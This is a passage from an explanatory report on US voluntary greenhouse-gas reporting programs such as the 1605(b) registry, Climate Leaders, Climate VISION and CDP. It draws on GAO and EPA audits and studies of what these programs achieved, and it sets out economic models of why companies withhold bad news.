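Carbon intensity is a fairer test, because dividing emissions by output removes most of the effect of growth. If the program had pushed companies to run cleaner plants, participants' carbon intensity should have fallen faster than non-participants'. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on it.

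That's the best available evidence on whether the registry changed behaviour, but it isn't conclusive. Companies chose whether to join, so participants and non-participants could differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Lyon suggested in 2007 that companies were more likely to join if they had cheap ways to cut emissions. Such companies would probably have improved faster anyway, which should have made the program look more effective than it was. But participants might also have had problems that slowed their progress, such as old coal plants that were expensive to replace, and these could hide a real benefit. There could also have been a benefit too small for the data to show.

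Comparing participants with non-participants could also understate the registry's effect. The database was public, so a utility could copy a good idea from it without filing a report. If that happened often, both groups would have improved because of the registry.

None of these problems affects the finding about selective disclosure. The reports and the fuel data are enough to establish that participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose, whatever the reason for the rise.

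The finding also does not mean that anyone lied. The invented utility would look bad in Kim and Lyon's comparison, even though its project saved exactly what the utility reported. "The problem is not that companies are lying," Lyon said in the University of Michigan press release. He blamed lax and inconsistent rules.

The comparison also covers only one industry. By 2004 more than half of the reporters came from outside electric power, and most of them had no comparable fuel filings. Even for utilities, such comparisons can reveal problems more basic than a flattering choice of baseline. *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP* (Stanny 2018) compared large American utilities' reports to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a private scheme that collects emissions data from companies, with the amounts they had to report by law. The voluntary totals should have been larger,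 but for some companies they were smaller.

### What the government checked

Congress had learned about most of these weaknesses years before Kim and Lyon's study. Representative Henry Waxman had asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), to review how the Department of Energy made sure the reports were accurate. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) covers the first two years of data, with 1,612 project reports and about 257 million tonnes of claimed reductions.

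GAO found that the department's desk reviewers asked about matters such as baselines but did not establish whether the reductions had happened. The reporters GAO contacted said these questions had improved their reports, and most considered the guidelines adequate.

The department also asked companies to rate the accuracy of their own data. They gave 633 ratings of high accuracy, about a quarter of the total, along with 1,697 of moderate accuracy and 209 of "not determined." This seems fairly honest, which is a reason to doubt that they were simply making numbers up. But a company can estimate a project's savings accurately and still leave out the rest of its emissions, and a self-rating would not reveal that.

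The program was also short of money, with a budget of $400,000 and about two federal staff by 1998. The department thought it had reviewed the first reports effectively but admitted that quality could fall if the workload grew without more resources. The number of projects reported more than doubled, from 967 for 1995 to 2,154 for 2004.

GAO also asked what incentive companies had to report accurately. The department and the reporters cited public recognition, the hope of future credits, public scrutiny and the criminal penalties for false statements. Some environmental groups replied that valuable credits would give companies a reason to exaggerate. They wanted spot checks of supporting documents, a verification process, public exposure of abuses and significant penalties.

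The environmental groups had the better argument. A company gets more recognition, and perhaps more credits, for reporting a larger reduction, even if the figure is wrong, unless someone is likely to find the error. The criminal law covers false statements, but it does little about a company that truthfully reports a reduction from one project while emissions from its other plants rise.

EPA had seen this problem when it helped write the guidelines. It wanted each company to report on all its operations and to measure reductions against its historical emissions. Together, these rules would have required the hypothetical utility to report its increase of 0.8 million tonnes. The Department of Energy rejected them because it feared losing participants.

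GAO's *Climate Change* (November 1998) includes an example of what worried EPA. A utility with four coal-fired plants replaces a coal boiler at one of them with a cleaner gas boiler and reports the difference as a reduction. But it also runs the other three plants for longer to produce the same amount of electricity, and its total emissions go up. The reported reduction is misleading because the utility has left out the project's effect on the other plants. The 1994 guidelines asked companies to describe such shifts wherever they could identify them, but a reviewer who saw only the report on the new boiler would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

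GAO examined how many of the reports would qualify under a stricter program that gave credits. Of the 250 reports for the first two years, 91 claimed organisation-wide reductions. Only 22, or about 9 percent of the total, claimed such reductions from a historical baseline. None had been independently verified, which a strict program would also require.

Some companies did report bad news. GAO describes a large Midwestern utility that measured its emissions against 1990 each year. In 1994 equipment failure shut down its nuclear plant, so it burned more fossil fuel, and its emissions rose above the 1990 level for the first time. It reported the increase. The registry's rules would have let it switch to a project or a hypothetical baseline that year, so at least this company was more candid than the rules required.

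### Would the reductions have happened anyway?

Even an accurate project report doesn't show whether the company would have done the same thing without any interest in the climate. In the GAO review, companies gave a reason for 1,335 of their projects. They said 100 were responses to federal, state or local requirements and eight were plant closings. They marked the other 1,227 "voluntary," which the department interpreted broadly enough to include ordinary business decisions.

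The largest reductions reported for 2004 came from projects that improved the performance of nuclear plants. One utility in GAO's examples had lengthened the time between refuellings from 18 months to 24 and shortened each shutdown. Every extra hour from a reactor can replace an hour of burning coal, so the effect on emissions may well have been large. But the utility had an obvious financial reason to make these changes anyway, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

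Hakes told Congress that the registry didn't need to determine whether projects would have happened anyway. He said that the "normal course of business" is hypothetical and that other companies could learn from a project whatever its motive. That is a good answer if the aim is to collect useful examples. But working out what the voluntary program achieved requires knowing which projects happened because of it, and the registry can't provide that information.

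### How often two companies reported the same tonne

Double reporting was another well-known problem with the registry's totals. Several reporters could claim the same tonne, as with the landfill projects. In an example from GAO, a household buys an energy-efficient appliance, and the manufacturer, the shop, the household and the utility that offered a rebate can each argue that they caused the reduction.

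Utilities differed on which emissions to count as their own. According to Hakes, some counted only emissions from the plants they owned, some added emissions from electricity they bought, and others also subtracted emissions from electricity they sold. He thought none of these definitions was obviously more correct than the others.

Hakes offered the reassurance that the direct and indirect labels made possible duplicates easier to find, and that indirect emissions and reductions were only "a small portion" of the total. The labels were useful, but the Energy Information Administration's later figures for reductions don't fit his second point. For 1997, the year he was discussing, they show 38 million tonnes of indirect project reductions, about a quarter of the total. The share for 2004 was similar, at 92 of 390 million tonnes.

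GAO couldn't easily determine how many reductions were claimed by more than one party, but the labels allow a rough upper limit. If every indirect reduction for 2004 duplicated someone else's report, removing all 92 million tonnes would still leave 277 million tonnes of direct reductions, which generally belong to whoever owns the source. Double reporting could therefore have inflated the project total by at most about a third, and probably inflated it by much less, because the owner of the source often wasn't in the registry.

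The baselines were a bigger problem, because nearly all of those 277 million tonnes depended on estimates of what would have happened otherwise, which no verifier could confirm. A Senate bill in 2003 would have let companies register past reductions only if they had a historical baseline. *Potential Credits for Early Compliance*, an appendix to the Energy Information Administration's analysis of the bill, was meant to provide only "a rough level" of the reductions companies might claim.

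### The case for the registry

The program's defenders could fairly reply that it was not designed to measure net reductions. GAO found that senior managers at the Department of Energy mainly wanted to let any interested party record its claims in a public database, and the 1994 guidelines had put broad participation first. Hakes considered it a success that more than 170 organisations had reported when, as he noted, the government gave them only a thank-you letter and a certificate.

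He also argued that the mix of reporting methods was useful because it let Congress use the database to see who would gain under different rules for credits. GAO's comparison of the 250 reports with stricter criteria is an example, and it would have been impossible if the registry had accepted only one type of report.

The defence of hypothetical baselines is stronger than critics tend to admit. A company's emissions can fall because it lost customers, or rise because it took customers from a dirtier competitor. Hakes said that absolute reductions are "often the product of circumstance rather than action." Some of the non-participants in Kim and Lyon's study probably reduced their emissions by shrinking. A registry that counted only changes from a past year would have credited them for that and given the invented utility no credit for a project that worked.

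This is a good reason to publish the hypothetical reduction next to the company's total, but it isn't a reason to let companies leave out the total. The fictional Illinois-Ohio Unlimited reported both, so the department knew how to do it.

The department had also hoped for more than a collection of examples. In the foreword to the 1994 guidelines, it was optimistic that companies' response would show that "voluntary programs can do the job." If the job was to limit emissions, the right test is total emissions, and these rose among participating electric utilities. Taking part also made no detectable difference to the utilities' carbon intensity.

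So the registry was a reasonable place to look up what companies had tried, but a poor guide to whether their emissions were falling. It was easy to confuse the two. In its summary for 2004, the Energy Information Administration gave the 277 million tonnes of direct reductions in the same paragraph as the country's total emissions of 7,122 million tonnes. It explained on the next page that nearly all of the reductions were measured against hypothetical baselines, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph could have thought that participants had cut their emissions by 277 million tonnes.

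## Did EPA's Climate Leaders and other voluntary schemes do better?

EPA lost the argument over the rules for 1605(b), but in 2002 it started its own program, Climate Leaders. EPA asked participants for what it had wanted from the registry, an inventory of the whole company's emissions and a goal measured against its actual emissions in a past year. Companies joined anyway, and their data were probably better than the registry's. It is much less clear that the program, which EPA closed after nine years, reduced their emissions.

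Several other voluntary schemes ran at about the same time, some with looser rules and some with stricter. None was a controlled experiment, but together they give some idea of which rules improved the data.

### How a company became a Climate Leader

A company joined Climate Leaders by signing a standard agreement with EPA. According to an April 2006 GAO audit, it then had to build an emissions inventory, write a plan for maintaining it, negotiate a goal and report every year.

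Most companies in Climate Leaders began with an inventory of their emissions. It had to cover six greenhouse gases across the whole corporation, according to *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program* (Futran, 2011), a master's project that drew on interviews with former members and staff. EPA offered up to 80 hours of free help and supplied the accounting rules, which it had adapted from a protocol by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Under the original 1605(b) guidelines, by contrast, each company could choose its own method.

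The plan explained how the company would collect its data, which facilities it would include and how it would catch mistakes. EPA's checklist for the plan had 30 items, and companies needed 19 of them in place within a year.

EPA then reviewed both documents and visited at least one site. The company had to agree to the choice of site, but EPA aimed for the one where errors were most likely to distort the total. The visits mostly turned up small omissions, such as propane for forklift trucks. An EPA official told GAO that first drafts generally contained about 95 percent of a company's emissions. That is the agency's opinion of its own program, and one visit can't reveal much about a company with dozens of plants. Still, the 1605(b) desk review included no plant visits. Climate Leaders companies could hire an outside verifier instead of using EPA's review, and six had done so by November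 2005.

Each member's goal had to cover at least all its American operations and run for five to ten years. It could be a cut in total emissions or in emissions intensity. EPA forecast how fast each industry would improve anyway and expected members to do markedly better. The base year had to be the most recent one with data, so a company couldn't claim old reductions or start from a year with unusually high emissions. EPA also checked that companies weren't meeting their goals just by shrinking or outsourcing. This partly answered an objection from defenders of the 1605(b) registry, who had pointed out that a company's emissions can fall because it loses customers.

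Finally, the company sent EPA a standard form each year with its total emissions and progress towards the goal. In return it got publicity, including press events, articles in trade journals, case studies and invitations to speak at conferences.

These are some of the goals on GAO's list.

| Company | Goal | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power | 4 percent cut in total US emissions | 2001–2006 |
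| Cinergy | 5 percent cut in total US emissions | 2000–2010 |
| General Electric | 1 percent cut in total worldwide emissions | 2004–2012 |
| Miller Brewing | 18 percent cut per barrel, US only | 2001–2006 |
| Pfizer | 35 percent cut per dollar of revenue, worldwide | 2000–2007 |

Pfizer's goal looks the most ambitious, but it allowed for a lot of growth. At 65 percent of the original intensity, revenue could rise by about 54 percent before total emissions passed their 2000 level:

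1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54

A higher drug price could also help meet that goal without any change at the factory. But intensity goals may have been less of a loophole in practice. EPA projected that four of the five companies due to reach their goals in 2005 would also cut their total emissions, although only one had promised to.

American Electric Power, listed in the table, had left its company-wide emissions out of its 1605(b) report for 2004, but it was evidently willing to make a company-wide commitment when a program required one.

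### Where members had got to by 2005

Climate Leaders had 74 members in November 2005. GAO counted how many had completed each step.

| Step | Members |
|---|---|
| Submitted a base-year inventory | 61 |
| Submitted a draft management plan | 60 |
| Set a goal | 38 |
| Received a site visit from EPA | 25 |
| Had a final, approved inventory | 11 |

Of the 38 goals, 19 were for total emissions and 18 for intensity, while IBM had one of each. Only 11 members had an approved inventory, so at least 27 had set a goal before EPA approved the emissions figure they would measure it against. This probably didn't matter much if the draft inventories were as complete as EPA thought, but the baselines could still change.

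EPA expected a company to agree on a goal within about two years. Of the 35 companies that joined in 2002, 13 still had no goal, and four of those hadn't begun negotiating one. EPA caused some of the delay by not finishing its reporting guidelines until April 2004. Some companies had complicated corporate structures or had lost the staff who were doing the work. One was in a lawsuit that would affect its future emissions and didn't want to commit to a goal before the case ended.

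EPA had no written policy for dealing with companies that fell behind. Officials said they could telephone, send a letter or, as a last resort, remove the company from the program. They had never removed one, although one had left because it lacked the resources to continue. EPA argued that it did more for the environment by continuing to work with companies that were making an honest effort. That seems sensible for any one company, but it let a company call itself a Climate Leader for three years without promising any reductions. GAO recommended a written policy with consequences for missing deadlines. EPA's reply listed the program's accomplishments and didn't address the recommendation.

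EPA estimated that the first 50 members of Climate Leaders produced at least 8 percent of U.S. emissions, which was no better than the 13 percent that 1605(b) covered for 2004. Coverage also depended heavily on a few members. American Electric Power alone produced almost half of the power-plant emissions of all the utilities in the program.

### Climate VISION and the trade associations

Climate VISION, which the Department of Energy launched in February 2003, recruited trade associations instead of companies. By November 2005 it had 15 participants, 14 of them representing industries such as cement, steel and electric power. The fifteenth was the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, which set no numerical goal because its members were too diverse.

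The department estimated that the associations' members produced over 40 percent of American emissions, about five times the share EPA claimed for Climate Leaders. But the associations made the promises, and the program didn't set goals for individual companies. It also mostly accepted the goals the associations offered.

Some of these goals relied on past progress. The American Chemistry Council promised an 18 percent cut in emissions intensity between 1990 and 2012. By its own account, the industry had already achieved a 12 percent cut by around 2000, before the program existed. The department said it would count only progress made after 2002. Nine of the 14 associations with numerical goals also said their success depended on government help, such as tax incentives or lighter regulation. The chemical industry thought its share of the national target would be "difficult, if not impossible"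 to meet without such help.

After joining, participants had to write a work plan and report their emissions. Eleven had finished a plan and five had reported. Three of the five had reported to EPA because they already belonged to its programs, so only two had reported to the Department of Energy. The count is slightly unfair, since the department expected most of the reports in 2006. But it had set no deadline or standard format and had no system for tracking who was late. Officials told GAO that they didn't expect to remove anyone, because the associations understood the political stakes.

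Both programs were supposed to help meet President Bush's target of cutting emissions intensity by 18 percent. In 2002, government forecasters expected a 14 percent fall without any new policy. By 2006 they expected 17 percent, mainly because energy had become more expensive. An 18 percent fall would therefore leave four percentage points to attribute to new policies under the first forecast, but only one under the second. The Department of Energy planned to measure Climate VISION's effect by comparing emissions with forecasts like these, so the measured effect would depend heavily on which forecast it used.

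### What Climate Leaders members achieved

EPA's *ENERGY STAR and Other Climate Protection Partnerships 2010 Annual Report* (2011) has the program's last full set of figures. All except the number of partners are running totals.

| | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 64 | 107 | 251 | 183 |
| First inventories submitted | 42 | 78 | 161 | 227 |
| Site visits | 9 | 46 | 109 | 160 |
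| Goals announced | 20 | 55 | 115 | 228 |
| Goals achieved | 0 | 8 | 18 | 38 |

The number of partners fell after 2008 partly because EPA moved smaller companies into a separate network in 2009. That network had 185 members by 2010, which brings the combined total to 368.

By 2010, EPA counted only 38 of members' 228 goals as met, or 17 percent, but members had announced about half of the 228 since 2008 and had at least five years to meet each one. The 2005 list is more useful because 34 of its 38 goals were due by 2010. Some of the goals met weren't on that list, including those of Best Buy and Oracle, but a fair number of the early members probably did what they had promised.

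This doesn't show that the program caused the reductions. Energy prices rose for several years, and the recession of 2007 to 2009 made it easier to meet a goal for total emissions. Of the 74 members in 2005, 60 also belonged to other EPA programs, and IBM belonged to 11 others. If IBM installed better lighting, several programs could reasonably claim the savings.

In 2005 EPA added up the reductions that 35 Climate Leaders members expected to make and got 8 million tonnes of carbon a year, equivalent to about 29 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was less than half of 1 percent of national emissions, and EPA said the total wasn't an official estimate of the program's effect. The 2010 annual report credits EPA's climate partnerships with avoiding 345 million tonnes of emissions that year, but the table behind that number has no row for Climate Leaders. Leaving it out sensibly avoided double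 counting, though it also means the report has no estimate of what the program itself achieved.

### Why EPA ended the program

On 15 September 2010, EPA told Climate Leaders members that it would wind the program down over the following year. In a letter from Gina McCarthy, who ran its air office, EPA (2010) explained that state and non-profit programs had become strong enough to serve companies that wanted to set goals, and that it had a new mandatory reporting program to run. McCarthy also wrote that Climate Leaders had helped inform the mandatory rules, which may be its most lasting achievement.

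Members were surprised, and some were furious. Futran interviewed nine company representatives and four EPA employees, and found that some members had kept their plane tickets to the October annual meeting just to complain to EPA in person. According to the interviews, the staff who ran the program had no say in the decision either. Several people thought that President Obama's appointees saw Climate Leaders as too friendly to industry and wanted to look tougher.

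Thirteen volunteers can't establish what senior officials were thinking, and the official explanation is plausible on its own. Climate Leaders had only about four full-time staff, and a compulsory program would collect much of the same emissions data, though it wouldn't negotiate company-wide goals. EPA left that to the states and non-profits, and said it couldn't endorse any particular non-profit program as a replacement.

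### How much can voluntary programs reduce?

*Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008), a report by EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, covers 11 of the agency's voluntary programs, most of them aimed at a single industry. Climate Leaders wasn't one of them, but its managers also had to persuade companies to do optional work.

Managers of seven of the 11 programs said the perceived cost of cutting emissions discouraged companies from joining. Three said that companies didn't want to share data or that data was hard to get, and three said companies were nervous about working with a regulator.

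The inspector general then used EPA's estimates of what it would cost to cut emissions in nine of the industries. The table gives the share of projected 2010 emissions that companies could avoid at each price.

| Industry | At no net cost | At up to $15 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 57 percent | 71 percent |
| Coal mining | 49 percent | 86 percent |
| Natural gas | 15 percent | 19 percent |
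| Aluminium | 8 percent | 42 percent |
| Magnesium | 0 percent | 98 percent |
| All nine industries | 19 percent | 43 percent |

The inspector general assumed that companies would volunteer only for the reductions that cost them nothing. The nine industries expected to emit 448 million tonnes in 2010, so the most that voluntary programs could save was:

0.19 × 448 ≈ 86 million tonnes

This was a little over 1 percent of national emissions. Even that would require every company to make every free reduction, which is unlikely because some won't meet with EPA staff.

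The assumption may be too strict in another way, since companies sometimes pay to protect their reputation or to keep regulators away. In Climate VISION, the magnesium industry promised to eliminate its emissions of sulphur hexafluoride, a very powerful greenhouse gas, by 2010. EPA estimated that none of this reduction was free. If the industry kept its promise, either some companies were willing to spend money or the estimates were wrong. But even a small cost is a good reason to doubt that companies will keep a promise nobody can enforce.

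The inspector general also found weaknesses in the data of eight of the 11 programs. The semiconductor program received its figures from a third party that had combined them and removed the companies' names, so EPA couldn't check any company's emissions. Only 12 percent of the 1,900 partners in WasteWise, a recycling and waste-reduction program, reported their annual results, while all seven partners in the aluminium program did. Small programs seemed to get a larger share of their partners to report, perhaps because it's easier to follow up with a few companies.

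None of the programs' agreements with companies included a penalty for failing to report. Program managers said they would lose members if they demanded baselines, specific goals or the right to check the data. Most of the programs had modelled their reporting requirements on 1605(b), although EPA said each program had since developed stricter methods.

### Did early joiners of Climate Challenge do better?

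Climate Challenge, the Department of Energy program that sent many electric utilities to the 1605(b) registry, is a good test of whether voluntary promises changed behaviour, because researchers could calculate the emissions of members and non-members from data the government already collected.

The utilities' trade associations signed a general agreement with the department in 1994, and individual utilities then signed their own. By 2000 there were 124 of these agreements, covering about 60 percent of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions. Each utility chose its own commitment and had to report on it every year. It could miss its target without penalty and leave whenever it liked.

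The Edison Electric Institute, which represents shareholder-owned utilities, was fairly open that it helped create the program to show that regulation was unnecessary. Every utility therefore had a reason to want the program to succeed, but little reason to cut its own emissions, because it would benefit from avoiding regulation whether or not it made cuts itself.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities, of which 62 joined at the launch ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. They first estimated how likely each utility was to join, from factors such as its size and the political pressure in its state, and then used those estimates to help explain its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000. This method is meant to separate the program's effect from differences that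 would have existed without it.

| Group, compared with non-members | Estimated difference in emissions rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All members | −0.055 | 0.152 |
| Early joiners | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | +0.194 | 0.223 |

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and as a rule of thumb an estimate should be at least twice as large before anyone takes it seriously. Only the result for early joiners passes:

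0.486 ÷ 0.180 = 2.7

So members as a whole did no better than non-members, which fits with Kim and Lyon's finding that joining 1605(b) made no significant difference to carbon intensity. An earlier study of Climate Challenge by Welch and colleagues, covering 50 large utilities up to 1997, also found no significant difference. But the utilities that joined at the start reduced their emissions rate more than those that stayed out.

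The direction of that effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. In Delmas and Montes-Sancho's example, an average utility that joins early goes from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour to 0.204 in four years. That 70 percent fall would mean replacing most of a typical utility's coal plants. They describe it as a 14.1 percent decrease, apparently after dividing by five years.

It's also unclear how much credit the program deserves for what the early joiners did. They had already spent more on pollution controls, were more likely to belong to the trade association and faced more political pressure. The statistical method adjusts for such differences only as far as the researchers could measure them. Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even non-members, and may have joined mainly because staying out had begun to look bad. In late 1995 the Council on Economic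 Priorities, a non-profit, put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly because it hadn't joined. Any utility could avoid that criticism by signing an agreement, and the rules didn't distinguish utilities that were cutting emissions from those that had only signed.

### CDP and the California registry

The Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP) relies on pressure from investors. It asks large companies about their emissions, their plans, and the risks they see from climate change. Companies can refuse, but their shareholders may care about the request.

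In *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, Matisoff (2011) compared CDP with state laws that required emissions reports. He matched the power plants of participating companies with similar plants outside each scheme and compared how their emissions changed over time. Plants whose owners took part in CDP reduced their carbon intensity relative to the others. The state laws had no such effect, and neither approach changed total emissions.

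One possible reason is that CDP's questions made managers think about where they were wasting fuel, while the state programs mostly collected numbers. CDP also put companies' answers in a searchable database, whereas anyone who wanted the state data had to request it from the state energy offices. But managers who were already working on efficiency might have been more willing to answer CDP's questions. Matisoff concludes that participation reflects changes that managers were making, which is consistent with both explanations.

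CDP's emissions data were less impressive. The 2018 study that found some utilities' CDP totals too low also found that the utilities differed in which emissions they counted as their own. Suppose a utility owns half of a plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year, and another company operates it. The utility can count 2 million tonnes if it reports by ownership, or none if it reports only the plants it operates. Both methods are legitimate, so a low total doesn't prove that a company hid anything. But to compare two utilities, a reader needs to know which method each one used. Most of the companies also reported figures that no outsider had verified.

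The California Climate Action Registry, a non-profit created by the state legislature in 2000, had stricter rules. Participants had to report all their emissions in California and have an outside verifier check them, so a company couldn't report only one good project. But it didn't have to include its plants in other states, so a national company could follow the rules and still leave out most of its emissions.

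The registry later handed its reporting role to The Climate Registry, a non-profit that covers all of North America. EPA says The Climate Registry helps organisations measure, report, verify and manage their emissions. Some former Climate Leaders members already belonged to it when EPA closed the program.

### Which rules went with better data?

The schemes differed most in what they required a participant to report and who checked it.

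| Scheme | What a participant had to report | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1605(b), original rules | Anything from one project to the whole company | Government desk review |
| Climate Challenge | Progress on a commitment it chose itself | Department of Energy review |
| Climate VISION | Emissions of an industry, in no set format | A contractor, once reports arrived |
| CDP | Company emissions, with a choice of boundaries | Usually nobody outside the company |
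| Climate Leaders | The whole company, by EPA's methods | EPA, with a site visit, or an outside verifier |
| California registry | All emissions in the state | An outside verifier |

Requiring companies to report on their whole operations seems to have made the most difference. That requirement is why American Electric Power's total emissions mattered in one program and were missing from another. Common accounting rules come next, because CDP's figures were hard to compare even though companies reported on more than single projects. Verification depends on both, since a verifier needs rules for what belongs in the total.

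The evidence for this ranking is fairly thin. The schemes differed in many ways, and companies with good data may have preferred the stricter ones. EPA was also the main judge of the quality of Climate Leaders' inventories, and nobody seems to have compared them with compulsory filings the way researchers did for CDP and 1605(b).

There is better evidence against the program managers who feared that stricter rules would drive companies away. Climate Leaders required a baseline, a company-wide inventory and a specific goal, and it still grew from 64 partners in 2004 to 251 in 2008. That is slightly more than the old 1605(b) registry, which had almost no requirements, attracted in any year. WasteWise had far more partners, but only 12 percent of its 1,900 partners reported. That is about 228 reports, almost exactly the number of first inventories that Climate Leaders had collected by 2010.

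The free help probably mattered. A company that joined Climate Leaders got two weeks of an expert's time and public praise from EPA, while under the revised 1605(b) it faced buggy software and a three-year wait. EPA was also lenient about Climate Leaders deadlines, so the program's growth doesn't prove that companies would have accepted the same rules if EPA had enforced them.

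## Why do companies that choose to report leave out bad news?

Utilities in the 1605(b) registry reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and nearly half of the reporters for 2004 gave no company-wide total. Companies like to look good, but in the simplest economic model of disclosure, hiding bad news doesn't help them do so, and they reveal almost everything even when no law requires it. So at least one of the model's assumptions must fail in practice, and the remedy depends on which one.

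### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can label a box or leave it blank but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. A sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

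Economists call this argument unravelling. To apply it to companies, suppose each company's environmental record has a value between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely. A company can prove its value or say nothing, and it wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible.

If every company is silent, outsiders assume each has the average value, 0.5. Companies above 0.5 gain by reporting. Once they report, the silent ones average 0.25, so companies between 0.25 and 0.5 report too. The silent average falls to 0.125, and this continues until every company with a value above 0 has reported.

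Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a customer in *Good News and Bad News*, and described the customer's attitude as "extreme skepticism." Grossman asked whether the law must compel disclosure or only forbid lying, and in this model a ban on lying is enough. The 1605(b) registry banned lying, so by this argument it should have worked almost as well as a mandatory program.

The argument holds only if outsiders can check what a company reports, know that the company has the facts, and draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom acknowledged that his version was extreme, because in it the customer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He did not explore the case where the customer cannot verify it.

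He did consider a customer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of those. A reader who reasoned this way about American Electric Power's 108 projects would not have concluded that the rest of the company was equally clean, but still wouldn't have learned the company's total emissions.

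### When outsiders can't tell what the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have any such information. Jiang (2025) works out the consequences in *Module 4*, a set of teaching notes, and the result is fairly simple when all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

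Suppose a company knows its own value with probability q. If it doesn't know, it has to stay silent, and it can't prove its ignorance. An informed company stays silent if its value is below some threshold x. So outsiders who hear nothing could be dealing with either of these:

- a company that doesn't know (a share 1 − q of all companies, with an average value of ½)
- a company that knows and is hiding a low value (a share qx, with an average value of x/2)

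A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by reporting or staying silent. Its value must therefore equal the average value of all the silent companies:

x = [(1 − q) × ½ + qx × x/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qx]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

qx² = (1 − q)(1 − 2x)

Adding (1 − q)x² to both sides makes the right-hand side a perfect square:

x² = (1 − q)(1 − x)²

Taking square roots and solving for x gives the threshold:

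x = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

Because all values are equally likely, x is also the share of informed companies that stay silent.

| Chance that a company knows its value (q) | Informed companies that stay silent | All companies that know and stay silent | Silent companies that know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 41 percent | 21 percent | 29 percent |
| 75 percent | 33 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
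| 90 percent | 24 percent | 22 percent | 68 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent | 9 percent | 90 percent |

When only half of all companies know their results, a company with bad news can hide among those that don't, and most silent companies don't know. When 90 percent know, about two-thirds of the silent companies are hiding bad news. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the same point more generally: for a given threshold, the more likely a sender is to be informed, the more likely its silence is to mean concealment.

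A duty to look for problems raises q, so it makes companies disclose more even if they remain free to say nothing, as long as outsiders know that the duty exists and that companies comply with it. Raising q from 50 to 90 percent cuts the total share of silent companies from 71 to 32 percent. But the share that know their records and stay silent hardly changes, because many companies that used to be ignorant now have something to hide. That share falls a lot, to 9 percent, only when nearly every company is informed. Those remaining companies have the worst records, so they are the ones a regulator would most want to hear from.

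Outside sources can also lead companies to disclose bad news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) shows that when investors learn bad news on their own, a company that had kept quiet may disclose what it knows, because the truth isn't as bad as investors now fear. A journalist or whistleblower who uncovers some facts can therefore prompt a company to disclose others. A good reputation has the opposite effect. Jiang shows that companies disclose less when outsiders expect good results, because silence then hurts them less.

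### When reporting costs something

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Jiang also sets out, explains silence differently. Every company knows its value and outsiders know that it knows, but reporting costs an amount c. A company worth x gets x − c if it reports. If every company below x is silent, outsiders value a silent company at x/2. The threshold is where these are equal:

x − c = x/2, so x = 2c

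If reporting costs 0.1, the worst 20 percent of companies stay silent, and if it costs 0.5, no company reports. Outsiders can't assume that a silent company is the worst possible, because it may just not be good enough to justify the expense.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines the two explanations by treating ignorance as an infinite cost of disclosure, but the explanations still suggest different remedies. In Verrecchia's model, lowering the cost of disclosure helps, but requiring companies to look for bad news changes nothing, because every company already knows what it would find.

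For a large company, the paperwork is probably a smaller burden than what other people do with the information. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised legal liability as a problem and suggested safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from some penalties for what it reports promptly and in good faith. They also supported giving the most detailed information only to trusted technical bodies.

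Companies may also withhold bad news because it could prompt rivals to move faster. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Warning others lets them prepare, but it also hints at how far the laboratory's research has got, and a competitor may respond by making its next investment sooner. In the model, laboratories that are further ahead lose more from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Those laboratories are presumably also the first to find new dangers.

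In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel can greatly reduce how often a warning prompts a rival to compete harder. Voluntary warnings can also make everyone safer despite the extra competition. If a laboratory gains from a warning only by reducing the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when it expects the overall risk to fall. This result is theoretical, and a real laboratory might have other motives, such as wanting publicity or regulation that burdens its competitors.

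### What happens when critics punish half the truth

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, found that punishing companies for reporting only their successes can backfire. They had noticed that activists often react more angrily to hypocrisy than to a poor record. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, for example, activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, while Exxon, a prominent climate sceptic, attracted less attention.

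In their model, a company has two activities, each of which succeeds or fails. Everyone knows the chance of success, but managers might not learn each result before they report. They can't lie, but they can leave results out. If the company reports one success and nothing else, an activist investigates, and may discover and punish a failure that the managers knew about. The activist never punishes a company for failing or for saying nothing.

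The penalty matters only when managers know of one success and one failure. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and each activity has an 80 percent chance of success. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas then give these values for the company after subtracting the expected penalty (the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost).

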